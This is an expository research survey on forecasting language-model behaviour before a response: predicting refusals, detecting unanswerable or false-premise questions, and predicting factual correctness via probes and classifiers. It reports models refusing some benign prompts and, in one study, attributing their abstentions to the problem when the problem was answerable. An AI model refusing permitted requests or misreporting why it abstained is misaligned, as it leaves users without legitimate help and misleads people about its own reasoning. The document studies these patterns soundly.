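In *CTO*, a paper from the company Alias Robotics, Mayoral-Vilches (2026) tested a small cybersecurity model on 300 aggressive security prompts and 300 benign ones. The model refused 81% of the aggressive prompts and 13% of the benign ones. Even a detector that perfectly separated the two kinds of prompt would correctly forecast whether the model would refuse for only 84% of the prompts, because it would miss the 39 benign prompts that the model refused and wrongly predict refusal for the 57 aggressive ones that it answered.

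### What each kind of forecast uses

There are four common ways to forecast a refusal before the model responds, and each draws on different information.

| Source of the forecast | What it uses | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier on the prompt's text | The prompt's wording and the model's past responses to other prompts | Everything the model computes about this prompt |
| First-token probability | The top-layer state, reduced to a probability for each possible first token | Signals that affect only later tokens |
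| The model's own prediction | The prompt and anything the model can report about itself | Whatever the model computes but cannot report |
| Probe on hidden states | The states at any layer and any position in the prompt | Patterns missing from its training examples |

A probe also needs access to the model's internal states, which companies with closed models rarely share. Outsiders can always try to predict a refusal from the prompt's text or by asking the model whether it will refuse, and some companies also provide the probabilities of the most likely tokens.

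### The prompt's text

Reuter and Schulze studied ChatGPT's refusals in early 2023, when outsiders could see only its responses. They labelled 1,706 responses by hand and used them to train a text classifier that recognised refusals with 96% accuracy. They then used this classifier to label ChatGPT's responses to 10,000 Quora questions, and trained a second one to predict those labels from the questions alone.

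The best classifier, which used Google's older language model BERT, was right 76% of the time on 985 questions with hand-labelled responses. A simpler classifier based on counts of words and short phrases reached 74%.

These figures are less impressive than they look because ChatGPT answered most of the questions. It complied with 93% of the sincere questions and 53% of those meant to provoke. Given the sample's mix of the two, a forecaster that always predicted compliance would have had an accuracy of about 69%, only seven points below BERT's.

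The classifiers relied heavily on subject matter. Plural names of groups, such as "girls" and "muslims", predicted refusal, as did "trump" and "stupid". Questions that began with "what are" predicted compliance. Such cues are crude, and in some cases changing one word changed the response. For instance, ChatGPT refused to tell a joke about women but told one about men.

Reuter and Schulze also defined refusal broadly. A third of the responses they hand-labelled as refusals answered a related but more acceptable question, and others contradicted an assumption in the prompt. A narrower definition might have made refusals easier to predict, since the classifier would have had fewer kinds of response to recognise.

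A text classifier takes little compute and works for any model, but it learns only how one version of the model behaved. After an update, the model may respond differently to the same question, and the classifier needs new labels.

### The probability of a refusal word

Refusals tend to open with the same few words. *SDialog* (2025), which describes a toolkit for building and studying dialogue systems, includes an example with Llama 3 8B. On harmful requests, the model gave "I" an average probability of 0.95 as the first token of its response. On harmless requests, the most likely first token was "Here", with an average probability of 0.26.

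Arditi and colleagues turned this regularity into a score. For each model, they listed a set *R* of tokens that typically begin its refusals. If *p*ₜ is the probability that the first output token is *t*, then

*P*(refusal) = Σ *p*ₜ, summed over all tokens *t* in *R*

For the Llama 3 and Gemma models, *R* contained only "I". For Qwen, it also contained "As", the start of "As an AI". They then took the log-odds:

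score = log[*P*(refusal) / (1 − *P*(refusal))]

The score is 0 when a refusal word has a probability of one half. It also spreads out probabilities near 0 and 1. For instance, probabilities of 0.99 and 0.999 have scores of 4.6 and 6.9.

The method needs no training examples, only the list of tokens, and the model computes the probabilities anyway. One weakness is that "I" can also begin a helpful response, such as "I recommend the second option". *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) addresses this by summing the probabilities of whole phrases. The probability of a phrase *y* after a prompt *x* is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed after the tokens before it:

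*P*(*y* | *x*) = *P*(*y*₁ | *x*) × *P*(*y*₂ | *x*, *y*₁) × …

Suppose "I" has a probability of 0.6 as the first token. The phrase "I cannot" has a probability of 0.54 if "cannot" follows with probability 0.9, but 0.06 if it follows with probability 0.1. The first-token score would be the same in both cases. Scoring phrases takes extra computation, and no phrase should be the beginning of another, or summing their probabilities would count some responses twice.

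Another weakness is that a response can change course after it begins, though this seems to be uncommon, at least for abstentions. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (2026) compared forecasts based on 17 opening tokens with the full responses of ten models. The two disagreed in 2.4% of cases, mostly because the model began to answer and then reversed.

The opening words of a response do not determine the rest of it. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) forced Qwen3 1.7B to begin with words typical of an abstention on questions it would otherwise have got wrong. Only about a third of the responses became abstentions, and the rest gave an answer. A first-token forecast therefore works as long as the opening words reflect what the model will do. An instruction to begin every response with a greeting could break the forecast without affecting whether the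 model refuses.

Kainan and Zychlinski (2025), in *Do Stop Me Now*, used the probabilities of all possible first tokens instead of a list of words. Their classifier compared each prompt with the three most similar examples and sorted it into one of four groups: refusals, thanks, greetings and ordinary chat. It was right more than 99% of the time for three small models. For GPT-4o it was right 97% of the time, even though OpenAI's service revealed only the 20 most likely tokens.

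These results are weaker evidence of forecasting than they seem, because Kainan and Zychlinski labelled prompts by source. They counted every prompt from a collection of harmful requests as a refusal, whether or not the model refused it. The classifier therefore separated openly harmful requests from ordinary ones, which is easier than predicting refusals.

Two of their smaller observations are more informative. When the system prompt forbade the model to give a recipe for Black Forest cake, a request for one moved towards the refusals, although a harm detector should not flag such a request. Requests with missing material, such as an instruction to translate a sentence the user had not supplied, also landed near the refusals. First-token probabilities may therefore show that a model is about to decline without showing why.

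### The model's own prediction

The simplest way to forecast a refusal is to ask the model. In *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, Gondil (2026) showed each of four models a request and asked whether it would refuse, how confident it was and how harmful the request seemed. Gondil then made the same request in a new conversation and compared the response with the prediction. The 300 requests covered ten sensitive topics and five levels of harm, and each had two paraphrases. The experiment produced 3,754 data points.

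Gondil measured the predictions with *signal detection theory*, which separates the ability to tell two cases apart from a general tendency to favour one of them. The hit rate *H* is the share of refused requests for which the model had predicted a refusal. The false alarm rate *F* is the share of answered requests for which it had predicted one. The sensitivity *d*′ and the bias *c* are

*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

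*c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

The function *z* converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so *z*(0.5) is 0 and *z*(0.84) is about 1. A *d*′ of 0 means the predictions are no better than chance. A negative *c* means the model predicts refusal too readily.

For Claude Sonnet 4, *d*′ was 3.51 and *c* was −0.42. Solving the two equations gives

*z*(*H*) = 3.51/2 + 0.42 = 2.18, so *H* is about 98.5%

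*z*(*F*) = −3.51/2 + 0.42 = −1.34, so *F* is about 9%

Claude Sonnet 4 predicted nearly all of its refusals, but also predicted a refusal for about one in eleven of the requests it went on to answer. The results for all four models, which newer models have since replaced, were as follows.

| Model | *d*′ | *c* | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.51 | −0.42 | 93.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.25 | 0.33 | 95.7% |
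| GPT-5.2 | 2.40 | 0.18 | 88.9% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.29 | −0.86 | 80.0% |

Llama had higher sensitivity than GPT-5.2 but lower accuracy, because it predicted far too many refusals. An operator could correct some of this by requiring stronger evidence before forecasting a refusal, but Llama's stated confidence would not help much, since even its most confident predictions were right only 76% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5's most confident predictions were right 98% of the time and covered 85% of cases.

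Predictions were much worse for requests that a model sometimes refused and sometimes answered. On requests that GPT-5.2 usually answered but sometimes refused, its *d*′ fell to 0.51. For an unbiased predictor, that corresponds to a hit rate of 60% and a false alarm rate of 40%.

Part of this drop is unavoidable. A model that behaves inconsistently will usually refuse one or two of the three versions of a request, so anyone who makes the same prediction for all three can be right at most two-thirds of the time. GPT-5.2 was right 66% of the time on the requests it usually answered. With three versions, the only possible refusal rates are also 0, 33, 67 and 100%. This accounts for Gondil's finding that almost no requests had a rate between 40 and 60%, which Gondil instead takes as a sign that models switch sharply from answering to refusing.

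The results also depend on what counts as a refusal. Claude and GPT models often decline part of a request and help with the rest. Gondil counted these responses as refusals. When only full refusals were counted, GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 88.9% to 56.8%, while Llama's barely changed.

A model may be able to predict its own refusals without any insight into its own workings, since it could judge how harmful a request is and guess what a typical assistant would do. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) sets a stricter standard for introspection, under which a model should predict itself better than a different model can from the same information.

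Gondil reports that models refused 57% of the requests labelled "likely harmful" (the fourth level) and only 0.3% of the borderline ones (the third). If they also refused everything at the fifth level and nothing at the first two, a rough calculation suggests that guessing "refusal" for the top two levels would be right about 93% of the time, the same as Claude Sonnet 4.

However, Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes departed from this rule. It mispredicted its response to 21% of the likely harmful requests, where the rule would be wrong on 43%, and to 9% of the borderline ones, where the rule would almost never be wrong. Its predictions therefore contained some information about which likely harmful requests it would answer. It is unknown whether another model could have predicted this equally well.

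### Hidden states against the alternatives

*Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior* reports that probes on the hidden states of a prompt can often predict how a model will behave over its whole response. Mayoral-Vilches tested refusals specifically, using a system that adds a question after the prompt about whether the model will refuse. A small trained component then scores the possible answers from the hidden states, which takes 58 milliseconds and generates no text. The method is partly a probe and partly the model's own prediction, because the hidden states it reads already reflect the added question.

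On the security prompts, this component reached an AUROC of 0.932. A hypothetical detector that perfectly separated aggressive prompts from benign ones would score about 0.84, counting ties as half. The hidden states must therefore carry information about refusals beyond whether a prompt is aggressive. The prompt text may also provide this information, since a text classifier could learn which kinds of attack the model tends to refuse.

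Settling this would require testing all four methods on the same prompts, but no published study appears to have done so for safety refusals. The closest study, by Kazei, compared two of them for abstentions. From a set of 784 factual questions, Kazei took those that a model had either declined or answered wrongly and tried to predict which had happened. One forecast came from a probe at the last prompt token, and the others came from four classifiers that used only features of the question, such as its words, length, subject and expected difficulty.

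The probe was 16.3 percentage points more accurate than the best text-based classifier for Gemma 2 2B, and 7.4 points more accurate for Qwen3 1.7B. For Llama 3.2 3B, the advantage was only 2.2 points, which was within the variation between test splits. Kazei also notes that choosing the best layer after seeing the results slightly favours the probe, so gains of a point or two mean little.

Openly harmful requests have a distinctive vocabulary, which helps a text classifier and might reduce the advantage of using internal states to predict safety refusals. But that advantage might instead be larger, because a model's treatment of unusual cases depends on its training, and the text of a prompt contains no information about that training.

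First-token probabilities are computed from the top-layer state at the last prompt token, so that state contains all the information in them. With enough good training examples, a flexible probe on that state should therefore predict refusals at least as well as a score based on first-token probabilities. With few examples, the probe may do worse, because it has to learn what the score gets from its list of refusal words.

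Any comparison will also depend heavily on the test prompts. If half are blatantly harmful and half are everyday requests, all four methods could score close to 100%, as Kainan and Zychlinski's classifier did. A useful test would need many harmless requests that the model refuses and many harmful ones that it answers. It would also need to label each prompt using several responses, so that researchers could tell a bad forecast from a model that behaves inconsistently.

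## Detecting questions that cannot be answered as asked

Safety refusals depend on how an answer might be used, but many abstentions result from a fault in the input. A passage may lack the needed fact, or the question may assume something false or have several possible meanings. These faults don't depend on the model, so a probe that detects them may not predict what a particular model will do.

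### Missing evidence

Most experiments give the model a passage and a question about it. In one example from SQuAD 2.0, a collection of questions about Wikipedia passages, the passage has Norman architecture just before Early Gothic, and the question is what came after Early Gothic. The passage doesn't contain the answer, but it is close enough to the topic that a model may give one anyway.

Slobodkin, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *The Curious Case of Hallucinatory (Un)answerability*, found that models encode that a question is unanswerable even when they make up an answer. They trained a linear classifier on 800 examples, using the top-layer state for the first token of the response. Its F1 score, which combines *recall* (the share of unanswerable questions it caught) with *precision* (the share of the questions it flagged that were unanswerable), was above 75% for each of three models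 on each of three datasets. The score dropped on datasets that the classifier had not trained on.

Lavi, Milo and Geva (2025), in *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, looked for a signal that transfers better. Their method has four steps:

1. **Compute candidate directions.** As Arditi and colleagues did for refusals, compute a difference in means (here, unanswerable minus answerable) at each layer and each formatting token after the request.
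2. **Choose one by steering.** The prompt tells the model to reply "unanswerable" if the passage lacks the answer, and both of the models tested start that word with the token "un". On separate examples, add each candidate *v* to the hidden state at its own layer and position. Record the probability *p* that the first output token is "un", and average log[*p* / (1 − *p*)] over the examples. Keep the candidate with the highest average.
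3. **Score new questions.** Project the hidden state *h* at the chosen layer and position onto the direction: *s* = *h*·*v* / ||*v*||.
4. **Set a threshold.** If a threshold flags a share *R* of the unanswerable questions and a share *F* of the answerable ones, its distance from perfection is √[(1 − *R*)² + *F*²]. Choose the threshold with the smallest distance.

For instance, a threshold that flags 80% of unanswerable questions and 15% of answerable ones has a distance of 0.25. It is better than one that flags 90% and 30%, which has a distance of 0.32.

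The labels in step 1 describe the prompt, but step 2 selects a direction by its effect on the model's output. Step 2 would reject even a candidate that separated the two groups perfectly if adding it did not make the model write "un". The chosen direction may therefore encode a mixture of whether the answer is missing and whether the model is about to abstain.

Lavi and colleagues tested Llama 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B on SQuAD and three other datasets. RepLiQA uses documents that are not on the web, so models cannot answer from memory. Natural Questions pairs Google searches with Wikipedia paragraphs, and MuSiQue questions require facts from several paragraphs. Each dataset supplied 1,200 training examples, 800 validation examples and 2,000 test examples, half of them unanswerable. The best directions were near the middle of each network, at layer 16 of 32 in Llama and layer 26 or 27 of 48 in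 Gemma.

A logistic-regression classifier had slightly higher recall than the direction on the classifier's training dataset, at 87.0% versus 83.6% for Llama and 86.4% versus 81.9% for Gemma. But on unseen datasets, the classifier's recall fell by an average of 30.2 points, and the direction's by only 7.4.

The small average drop conceals large swings, as these results for Llama show:

| Source of direction | Test dataset | Flagged, original threshold (unanswerable / answerable) | Flagged, new threshold (unanswerable / answerable) |
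|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | MuSiQue | 97.9% / 83.6% | 76.7% / 22.8% |
| MuSiQue | SQuAD | 18.5% / 0.4% | 78.1% / 13.0% |
| Natural Questions | MuSiQue | 96.0% / 71.8% | 95.8% / 70.7% |

With the threshold from SQuAD, the detector had high recall on MuSiQue only because it flagged nearly every question as unanswerable. F1 averaged over answerable and unanswerable questions penalises this. By that measure, the direction scored 1.8 to 11.9 points higher than the classifier when transferred to the other three datasets, but 8.4 to 12.2 points lower when transferred to MuSiQue.

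The new thresholds come from validation examples in the test dataset, with the direction unchanged. On average, they brought transferred directions to within 2.6% of directions derived from the test dataset itself. The new threshold barely helped in the table's last row, however, so the direction in that row must separate MuSiQue's two groups poorly. Choosing a new threshold also requires labelled examples from every new source of questions. Lavi and colleagues tested new thresholds only with the direction, so it is unclear how much they would have improved the classifier.

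They also inspected 100 of the direction's errors on SQuAD and Natural Questions. The direction was clearly at fault in 53, but in 26 the dataset's label was wrong. For example, one question asks where in the body the ileum is, and the dataset labels it unanswerable even though the passage describes the ileum as the last part of the small intestine. Natural Questions accounted for 18 of the 26 wrong labels. Its unanswerable examples replace the correct paragraph with a similar one from the same article, and the replacement sometimes contains the answer too. The direction's true accuracy could be higher or lower than measured, because some of its apparent successes may also match wrong labels.

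Steering with the direction changed how often the models abstained, whether or not the passage answered the question. At the highest steering strength, adding the direction made the models abstain on 96.8% of unanswerable questions and 95.2% of answerable ones. When it was subtracted, they abstained on 19.4% and 2.0%, respectively.

Sparse autoencoder features have not solved the transfer problem. Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, searched Gemma 2 for single features that indicate answerability in SQuAD. The best feature was about 80% accurate, compared with 90% for a linear probe. Both methods transferred well to equations with an undefined variable. The features did badly on yes/no questions about a passage, and the linear probe did badly on questions about the ages of celebrities and unknown people. Some other features worked well on the yes/no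 and celebrity questions, but the SQuAD search did not find them.

### False premises

A false premise can lead a model to answer a question incorrectly even when it answers a direct question about the same facts correctly. According to *Whispers that Shake Foundations* (2024), Llama 2 13B correctly answered all of 4,004 direct questions, but only 24.3% of the corresponding questions with a false premise. Models also differ in how often they reject false premises. In *LLMs Struggle to Reject False Presuppositions when Misinformation Stakes are High* (2025), a Llama model rejected 50% of false presuppositions and a Mistral model only 2.4%.

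Wagner's probes separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an AUROC of 0.97 to 0.99. Wagner also tested five models on CREPE, a dataset of questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. This test used 500 sound questions and 500 with false premises. Because both kinds come from the same forum, they differ less in wording than the questions in the earlier test.

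| Method | AUROC on CREPE |
|---|---|
| Confidence in the output | 0.49 to 0.58 |
| Word-counting classifier | 0.59 |
| Asking the model whether the premise is sound | 0.43 to 0.67 |
| Logistic regression on hidden states | 0.69 to 0.73 |
| Difference in means on hidden states | 0.74 to 0.78 |

Hidden states clearly improve prediction here over the wording alone. But the best result is far below 0.97, so much of the earlier probes' success probably came from how that benchmark was built. Lavi and colleagues' directions, derived from questions about passages, also did only modestly on CREPE, with F1 scores of 59 to 62% after a change of threshold. These scores are still some evidence that several kinds of unanswerable question share a component.

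Even a moderate signal can help a model correct false premises. Wagner gave Llama 3.1 8B 120 CREPE questions with false premises and 120 sound ones. Under an ordinary prompt, the model never explicitly challenged a premise. When told to point out false assumptions, it challenged 74% of the false premises but also 57% of the sound questions, in one case wrongly objecting that Neosporin is not an antibiotic.

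Wagner then gave the instruction only for the 35% of questions that a probe rated most suspect. The model challenged 42% of false premises and 14% of sound questions. When a random 35% of questions got the instruction instead, the rates were 26% and 20%, so the improvement came from the probe's choice of questions.

About a quarter of the questions in CREPE have a false premise. At that rate, half of the model's challenges would be justified with the probe, compared with 30% if the model always received the instruction. But with the probe, the model would miss more than half of the false premises. Its challenges can also be wrong in their details. When the model always received the instruction, an automatic check accepted its correction for only 47% of the false premises.

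### Ambiguous questions

An ambiguous question has a different answer for each of its meanings. In *Sparse Neurons Carry Strong Signals of Question Ambiguity in LLMs*, Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025) paired ambiguous questions with clarified versions, such as "Who was the president in 1989?" with the same question about Russia. They averaged each question's hidden states over all its tokens and trained a linear probe on 400 questions of each kind to distinguish them. The probe was 91 to 97% accurate in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

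The averaged state contains thousands of numbers, which Zhang and colleagues call neurons. A probe using only one neuron came close to the full probe's accuracy in Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B, as did a probe using three in Llama 3.1 8B. The same neurons stood out in both datasets tested.

However, the probe may partly be measuring length. Clarifying a question usually makes it longer, and Zhang and colleagues did not compare their probe with a classifier that saw only the question's length or words. The probe uses hidden states averaged over tokens, and this average can reveal length. In many language models, a few numbers in the hidden state are very large at the first token and small everywhere else, so their average falls as the question gets longer. The signal also appeared within the first five layers, which a surface property such as length could plausibly explain. The small probes flagged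 only about 2 to 11% of ordinary trivia questions as ambiguous, but this does not rule out length, because trivia questions also tend to be long and detailed.

Steering only these one to three numbers made the models abstain on 12 to 52% of the ambiguous questions they had previously answered. Steering the whole state raised this to between 54 and 93%. The numbers that best identify ambiguous questions therefore only partly determine whether the model abstains.

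### Why detection does not predict abstention

A model can encode that a question is unanswerable and answer it anyway. When Slobodkin and colleagues gave Flan-T5 an ordinary prompt for Natural Questions, the F1 score of its abstentions was 5.7%. The score rose to 85.6% when the prompt mentioned that a question might be unanswerable. A linear classifier applied to the model's hidden states scored about 86% with either prompt, so the hint changed the model's behaviour without making the questions easier to classify.

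Flan-UL2 makes some use of the information in its hidden state about whether a question is answerable. When Slobodkin and colleagues removed the part of the hidden state that linearly separates answerable from unanswerable questions, the F1 score of the model's abstentions on SQuAD fell from 50.1% to 31.2%.

Conversely, models sometimes abstain on questions that have a definite answer. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave three commercial models logic problems in which a statement was either true or false. When they added "Unknown" as a third option, the models chose it for 34.5% of the problems, and accuracy fell by 19.8 points.

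Ling and colleagues then removed the option and repeated the problems on which the models had abstained. The models got about 66% right, compared with 50% expected by chance. If a model knows the answer to a share *k* of these problems and guesses on the rest, then

*k* + (1 − *k*)/2 = 0.66, so *k* = 0.32

By this estimate, the models could solve about a third of the problems they had abstained on. The rest of their answers are consistent with guessing, so many of the abstentions may have reflected real uncertainty. Accuracy ranged from 52.5% for GPT-5.4-nano on one of the two datasets to 83.4% in the best case.

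When Ling and colleagues replaced the option "Unknown" with an irrelevant word, "Triangular" or "Cerulean", the models chose it almost as often. In one response, the model wrote that it was using "Cerulean" as a placeholder for uncertainty. However, adding "Unknown" to questions with four options had little effect, and its effect on true/false problems was weaker in larger models.

The models chose "Unknown" for 85.1% of problems whose premises left the answer undetermined, and for 34.5% of problems whose premises determined it. On a test with equal numbers of each, a perfect detector of undetermined problems would correctly predict whether the models abstained only about 75% of the time. It would miss every abstention on a determined problem and wrongly predict abstention on 14.9% of the undetermined ones.

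Asking a model why it abstained would not show whether the problem had no answer or the model could not find it. When Ling and colleagues asked models to explain their abstentions on problems that had an answer, the models attributed them to the problem rather than their own ability at least 94.6% of the time.

The choice of layer may matter too. In the open model Olmo 3 7B, the probability of "Unknown" rose sharply only in the last eight layers. Lavi and colleagues took their directions from near the middle of the network, where a probe might miss an abstention that the answer options trigger in later layers. Ling and colleagues did not test whether a probe would miss it, and their evidence that the middle layers still encode the correct answer is indirect.

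### Questions about images

Vision-language models take images as well as text, so a question can be unanswerable in more ways. In *Dr. No*, Hasanov, Renzulli and colleagues (2026) made questions unanswerable by pairing them with the wrong image or removing the correct option. They gave these to LLaVA 1.6 Mistral 7B and looked for sparse features at the last prompt token that distinguished correct abstentions from correct answers. One feature did this with an AUROC of 0.998 on these examples.

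Hasanov and colleagues then strengthened the features linked to abstaining and weakened those linked to answering while the model processed the prompt. On UNK-VQA, a separate benchmark, correct abstentions rose from 33.2% to 50.3%, but correct answers fell from 37.5% to 31.5%. A simpler method, which rejected answers that the model rated as unlikely to be correct, did nearly as well, with 48.5% correct abstentions and 30.4% correct answers.

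Another benchmark pairs each answerable question with an unanswerable version, and the model must handle both correctly. When the question did not match the image, steering succeeded on 57.6% of pairs, compared with 54.9% for the best confidence-based method. When the correct option was missing, steering succeeded on 30.2%, compared with 41.3% for the best confidence-based method. In that case the question matches the image, so the model has to detect that none of the options is right.

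Hasanov and colleagues also steered another vision-language model, Qwen3.5 2B, on questions without images. This improved the balance between correct answers and correct abstentions in mathematics, but not on MuSiQue, where correct abstentions rose only from 83.3% to 85.7% and some correct answers were lost. They suggest that detecting an unanswerable MuSiQue question may require combining several facts, which the model may not have done by the last prompt token. This may also be why recall was lowest for MuSiQue when Lavi and colleagues tested each direction on the dataset it came from.

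## Forecasting whether the model knows the answer

A model that never learned a fact can wrongly answer a clear question about it, even if the answer is documented. Gaps in knowledge differ between models, so researchers have to run the model to label these questions, whereas a false premise is false for every model. They mark each of the model's answers right or wrong, then train a forecaster to predict the mark before the model writes anything.

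### Early forecasts

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, trained Anthropic's models to estimate P(IK), for "I know", the probability that they would answer a question correctly. The model wrote 30 answers to each trivia question in the large TriviaQA dataset. If 20 were right, the training data contained 20 copies of the question labelled as known and 10 labelled as unknown. An extra output at the last token of the question learned to predict the label. Unlike probe training, this training also changed the model's own weights.

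On new trivia questions, the estimates of the largest model (52 billion parameters) closely matched how often it was right. Kadavath and colleagues then tested it on other tasks, with these AUROCs:

| Test | Trained on trivia only | Trained on trivia, arithmetic, story completion and code |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| Story completion | 0.606 | 0.853 |
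| Short Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| GSM8K (school maths word problems) | 0.624 | 0.752 |

Neither version was trained on GSM8K. The probabilities transferred worse than the rankings. On story completion, for example, the version trained only on trivia gave almost every item a low probability.

P(IK) also depended on information in the prompt. When the model was asked which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, P(IK) was 18%. It rose to 78% when the prompt included the Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame.

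In *LLM Internal States Reveal Hallucination Risk Faced With a Query*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2024) left Llama 2 7B unchanged and trained a small neural network on its hidden state at the last token of the query. The network predicted whether Llama 2 would hallucinate, and its accuracy averaged 84.3% across 15 types of task. Accuracy was 96.0% for converting numbers but only 74.2% for dialogue. Asking Llama 2 whether it could answer accurately was much less useful, because it nearly always responded that it could.

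The average is high partly because Ji and colleagues labelled a response only when three automatic measures of quality agreed, which left out borderline cases. The forecaster was also less accurate on tasks it hadn't trained on. Its accuracy was 65.1% on translation after training on question answering, and only 37.5% on question answering after training on translation.

### A direction learned from trivia

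*No Answer Needed* tests a simpler forecaster on six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The models answered 60,000 TriviaQA questions, always choosing the most probable token. The forecaster is the difference-in-means score described earlier. Its direction runs from the average hidden state for questions the model answered wrongly to the average for those it answered correctly. Of these questions, 10,000 were used only to choose the layer. Forecasts improved in deeper layers until about the middle of each network, then levelled off.

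The experiment compared the direction with three forecasts that use no hidden states. One was the model's stated confidence, a percentage it gave when asked how likely it was to answer correctly. The other two came from text classifiers that received an *embedding* of each question, a list of 3,072 numbers that a separate OpenAI model computes to represent the question's meaning. One classifier used logistic regression, and the other used boosted decision trees, which can learn more complicated patterns.

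The direction and the text classifiers were trained only on trivia. The other tests covered the birth years of notable people, the countries of cities, the winners of Olympic events, simple sums and GSM8K problems. The AUROCs below are averaged over the six models.

| Forecast | Trivia | People | Cities | Medals | Sums | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direction in hidden states | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.83 | 0.56 |
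| Embedding, logistic regression | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.57 |
| Embedding, boosted trees | 0.86 | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.54 |
| Stated confidence | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.54 |

On new trivia questions, the boosted trees, which used only the question's text, forecast better than the direction for all six models. The direction did better when the subject changed. A plausible explanation is that the text classifiers learned which trivia topics each model was weak on, while the direction captured something more general, such as how familiar the model was with the person or place in the question. That would fit with other researchers' finding that some internal features respond to known and unknown entities.

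The method may also explain part of the advantage. Lavi and colleagues found that, for unanswerable questions, a difference in means usually transferred better than a classifier trained on the same hidden states. *No Answer Needed* used a difference in means for the hidden states but trained classifiers for the embeddings, so the predictors it compared differ in both information and method.

The pattern in the averages does not hold for every model and dataset. On medals, the direction reached 0.77 for Llama 3.3 70B but only 0.59 for Qwen 2.5 7B, where logistic regression on the embedding did slightly better. On sums, Llama 3.3 70B's stated confidence reached 0.91, compared with 0.84 for the direction.

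As few as 160 trivia questions were enough to find a usable direction, and 2,560 worked as well as the full training set of about 48,500. This makes the direction easy to recompute when a developer updates a model.

A direction can rank questions on a new subject well and still give poor yes-or-no forecasts. For Ministral 8B, the direction learned from trivia ranked questions about cities with an AUROC of 0.84, but its accuracy was only 50% with the cut-off learned from trivia. Learning both the direction and the cut-off from questions about cities raised accuracy to 77%.

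### Why mathematics is different

On GSM8K, the trivia direction scored between 0.50 and 0.60 for every model, and adding more trivia questions did not help. Numbers alone cannot explain the low scores, because the same direction worked well on arithmetic such as 531 times 955. GSM8K's word problems differ in that they require several steps. The example answers in the prompt also gave only a final number, and the models solved only 11 to 44% of the problems.

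One possible reason is that a model may already have retrieved a fact, or failed to, by the last prompt token. For a word problem, most of the calculation may still be ahead, so the hidden state contains less information about whether the model will succeed.

Hidden states do carry some information about success in mathematics, however. When the direction and cut-off came from GSM8K, accuracy rose from about 50% to 65–67%. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, trained probes directly on mathematics and did better still. For Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B, their probe had an average AUROC of 0.84 over three sets of problems, compared with 0.64 for a word-counting classifier. One set contained only 30 problems, so the average is imprecise. These results suggest that the failure on GSM8K came mainly from using a direction and cut-off fitted to other data, and that a forecaster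 for mathematics needs labelled mathematics problems.

### Why studies disagree

Studies reach different conclusions about how much hidden states improve forecasts, partly because they use different baselines. For example, Di Cicco (2026), in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, gave 444 programming tasks from the benchmark LiveCodeBench to Qwen3 4B. The model's first attempt passed the tests on 40% of them. A probe at the last prompt token predicted with an AUROC of 0.881 which attempts would pass, while a forecast based only on prompt length reached 0.657.

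Di Cicco also checked whether the probe was just measuring prompt length. For each of the 2,560 numbers in the hidden state, he fitted a straight line that predicted the number from the prompt's length, then subtracted the prediction. A probe trained on what remained still reached 0.842, so length explains little of the probe's performance.

But length is a weak baseline. Lugoloobi and colleagues used the same benchmark with Qwen2.5-Coder 3B and included a classifier based on word counts. Length scored 0.64, word counts 0.86 and the probe 0.91. The probe beat word counts by only 0.05, and with a few hundred test problems, some of that gap could be chance. Much of the success of Di Cicco's probe may therefore also come from information in the wording. Testing this would require a word-count baseline on the same tasks and model.

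Forecasting performance also depends on the dataset. Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, measured how well the questions alone predict whether a model will answer correctly. They trained a forecaster on embeddings from a sentence-embedding model with only 22.7 million parameters, which has no access to the larger model's hidden states and presumably stores few facts. The forecaster's AUROC for predicting whether Llama 3 8B would answer correctly ranged from 0.67 to 0.83 across datasets.

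Several shortcuts make this possible. A model may be strong in one subject and weak in another, so recognising the subject is enough for a fair forecast. The form of the question also helps, since a guess on a yes/no question is right half the time. Some answer keys are incomplete. For instance, a key that lists only physics as Daniel Bernoulli's field marks other correct answers as wrong, and a forecaster can learn which kinds of question tend to have incomplete keys.

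To limit these shortcuts, Seo and colleagues used different subjects for training and testing. For Mintaka, one of their question sets, they also removed questions with only two possible answers. The AUROCs for Llama 3 8B were:

| Test | Question embedding | Probe on hidden states | One-word confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel, same subjects | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.69 |
| ParaRel, new subjects | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
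| Mintaka, original | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| Mintaka, new subjects, no two-choice questions | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.76 |

On ParaRel, a set of simple factual questions, the probe's AUROC fell sharply on new subjects, but its lead over the embedding rose from 0.06 to 0.13. The high score on familiar subjects therefore reflects the questions more than the model's knowledge. Even the lead of 0.13 may overstate what the hidden states reveal about the model itself, since a better text model might extract more from the same questions.

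The last column shows a simpler signal. Seo and colleagues told Llama to answer in one word and averaged the probabilities of its most likely first tokens. On new subjects, this average beat the probe on both datasets, even though it reduces the model's state to a single number. A comparison that omits it can make a probe look more useful than it is.

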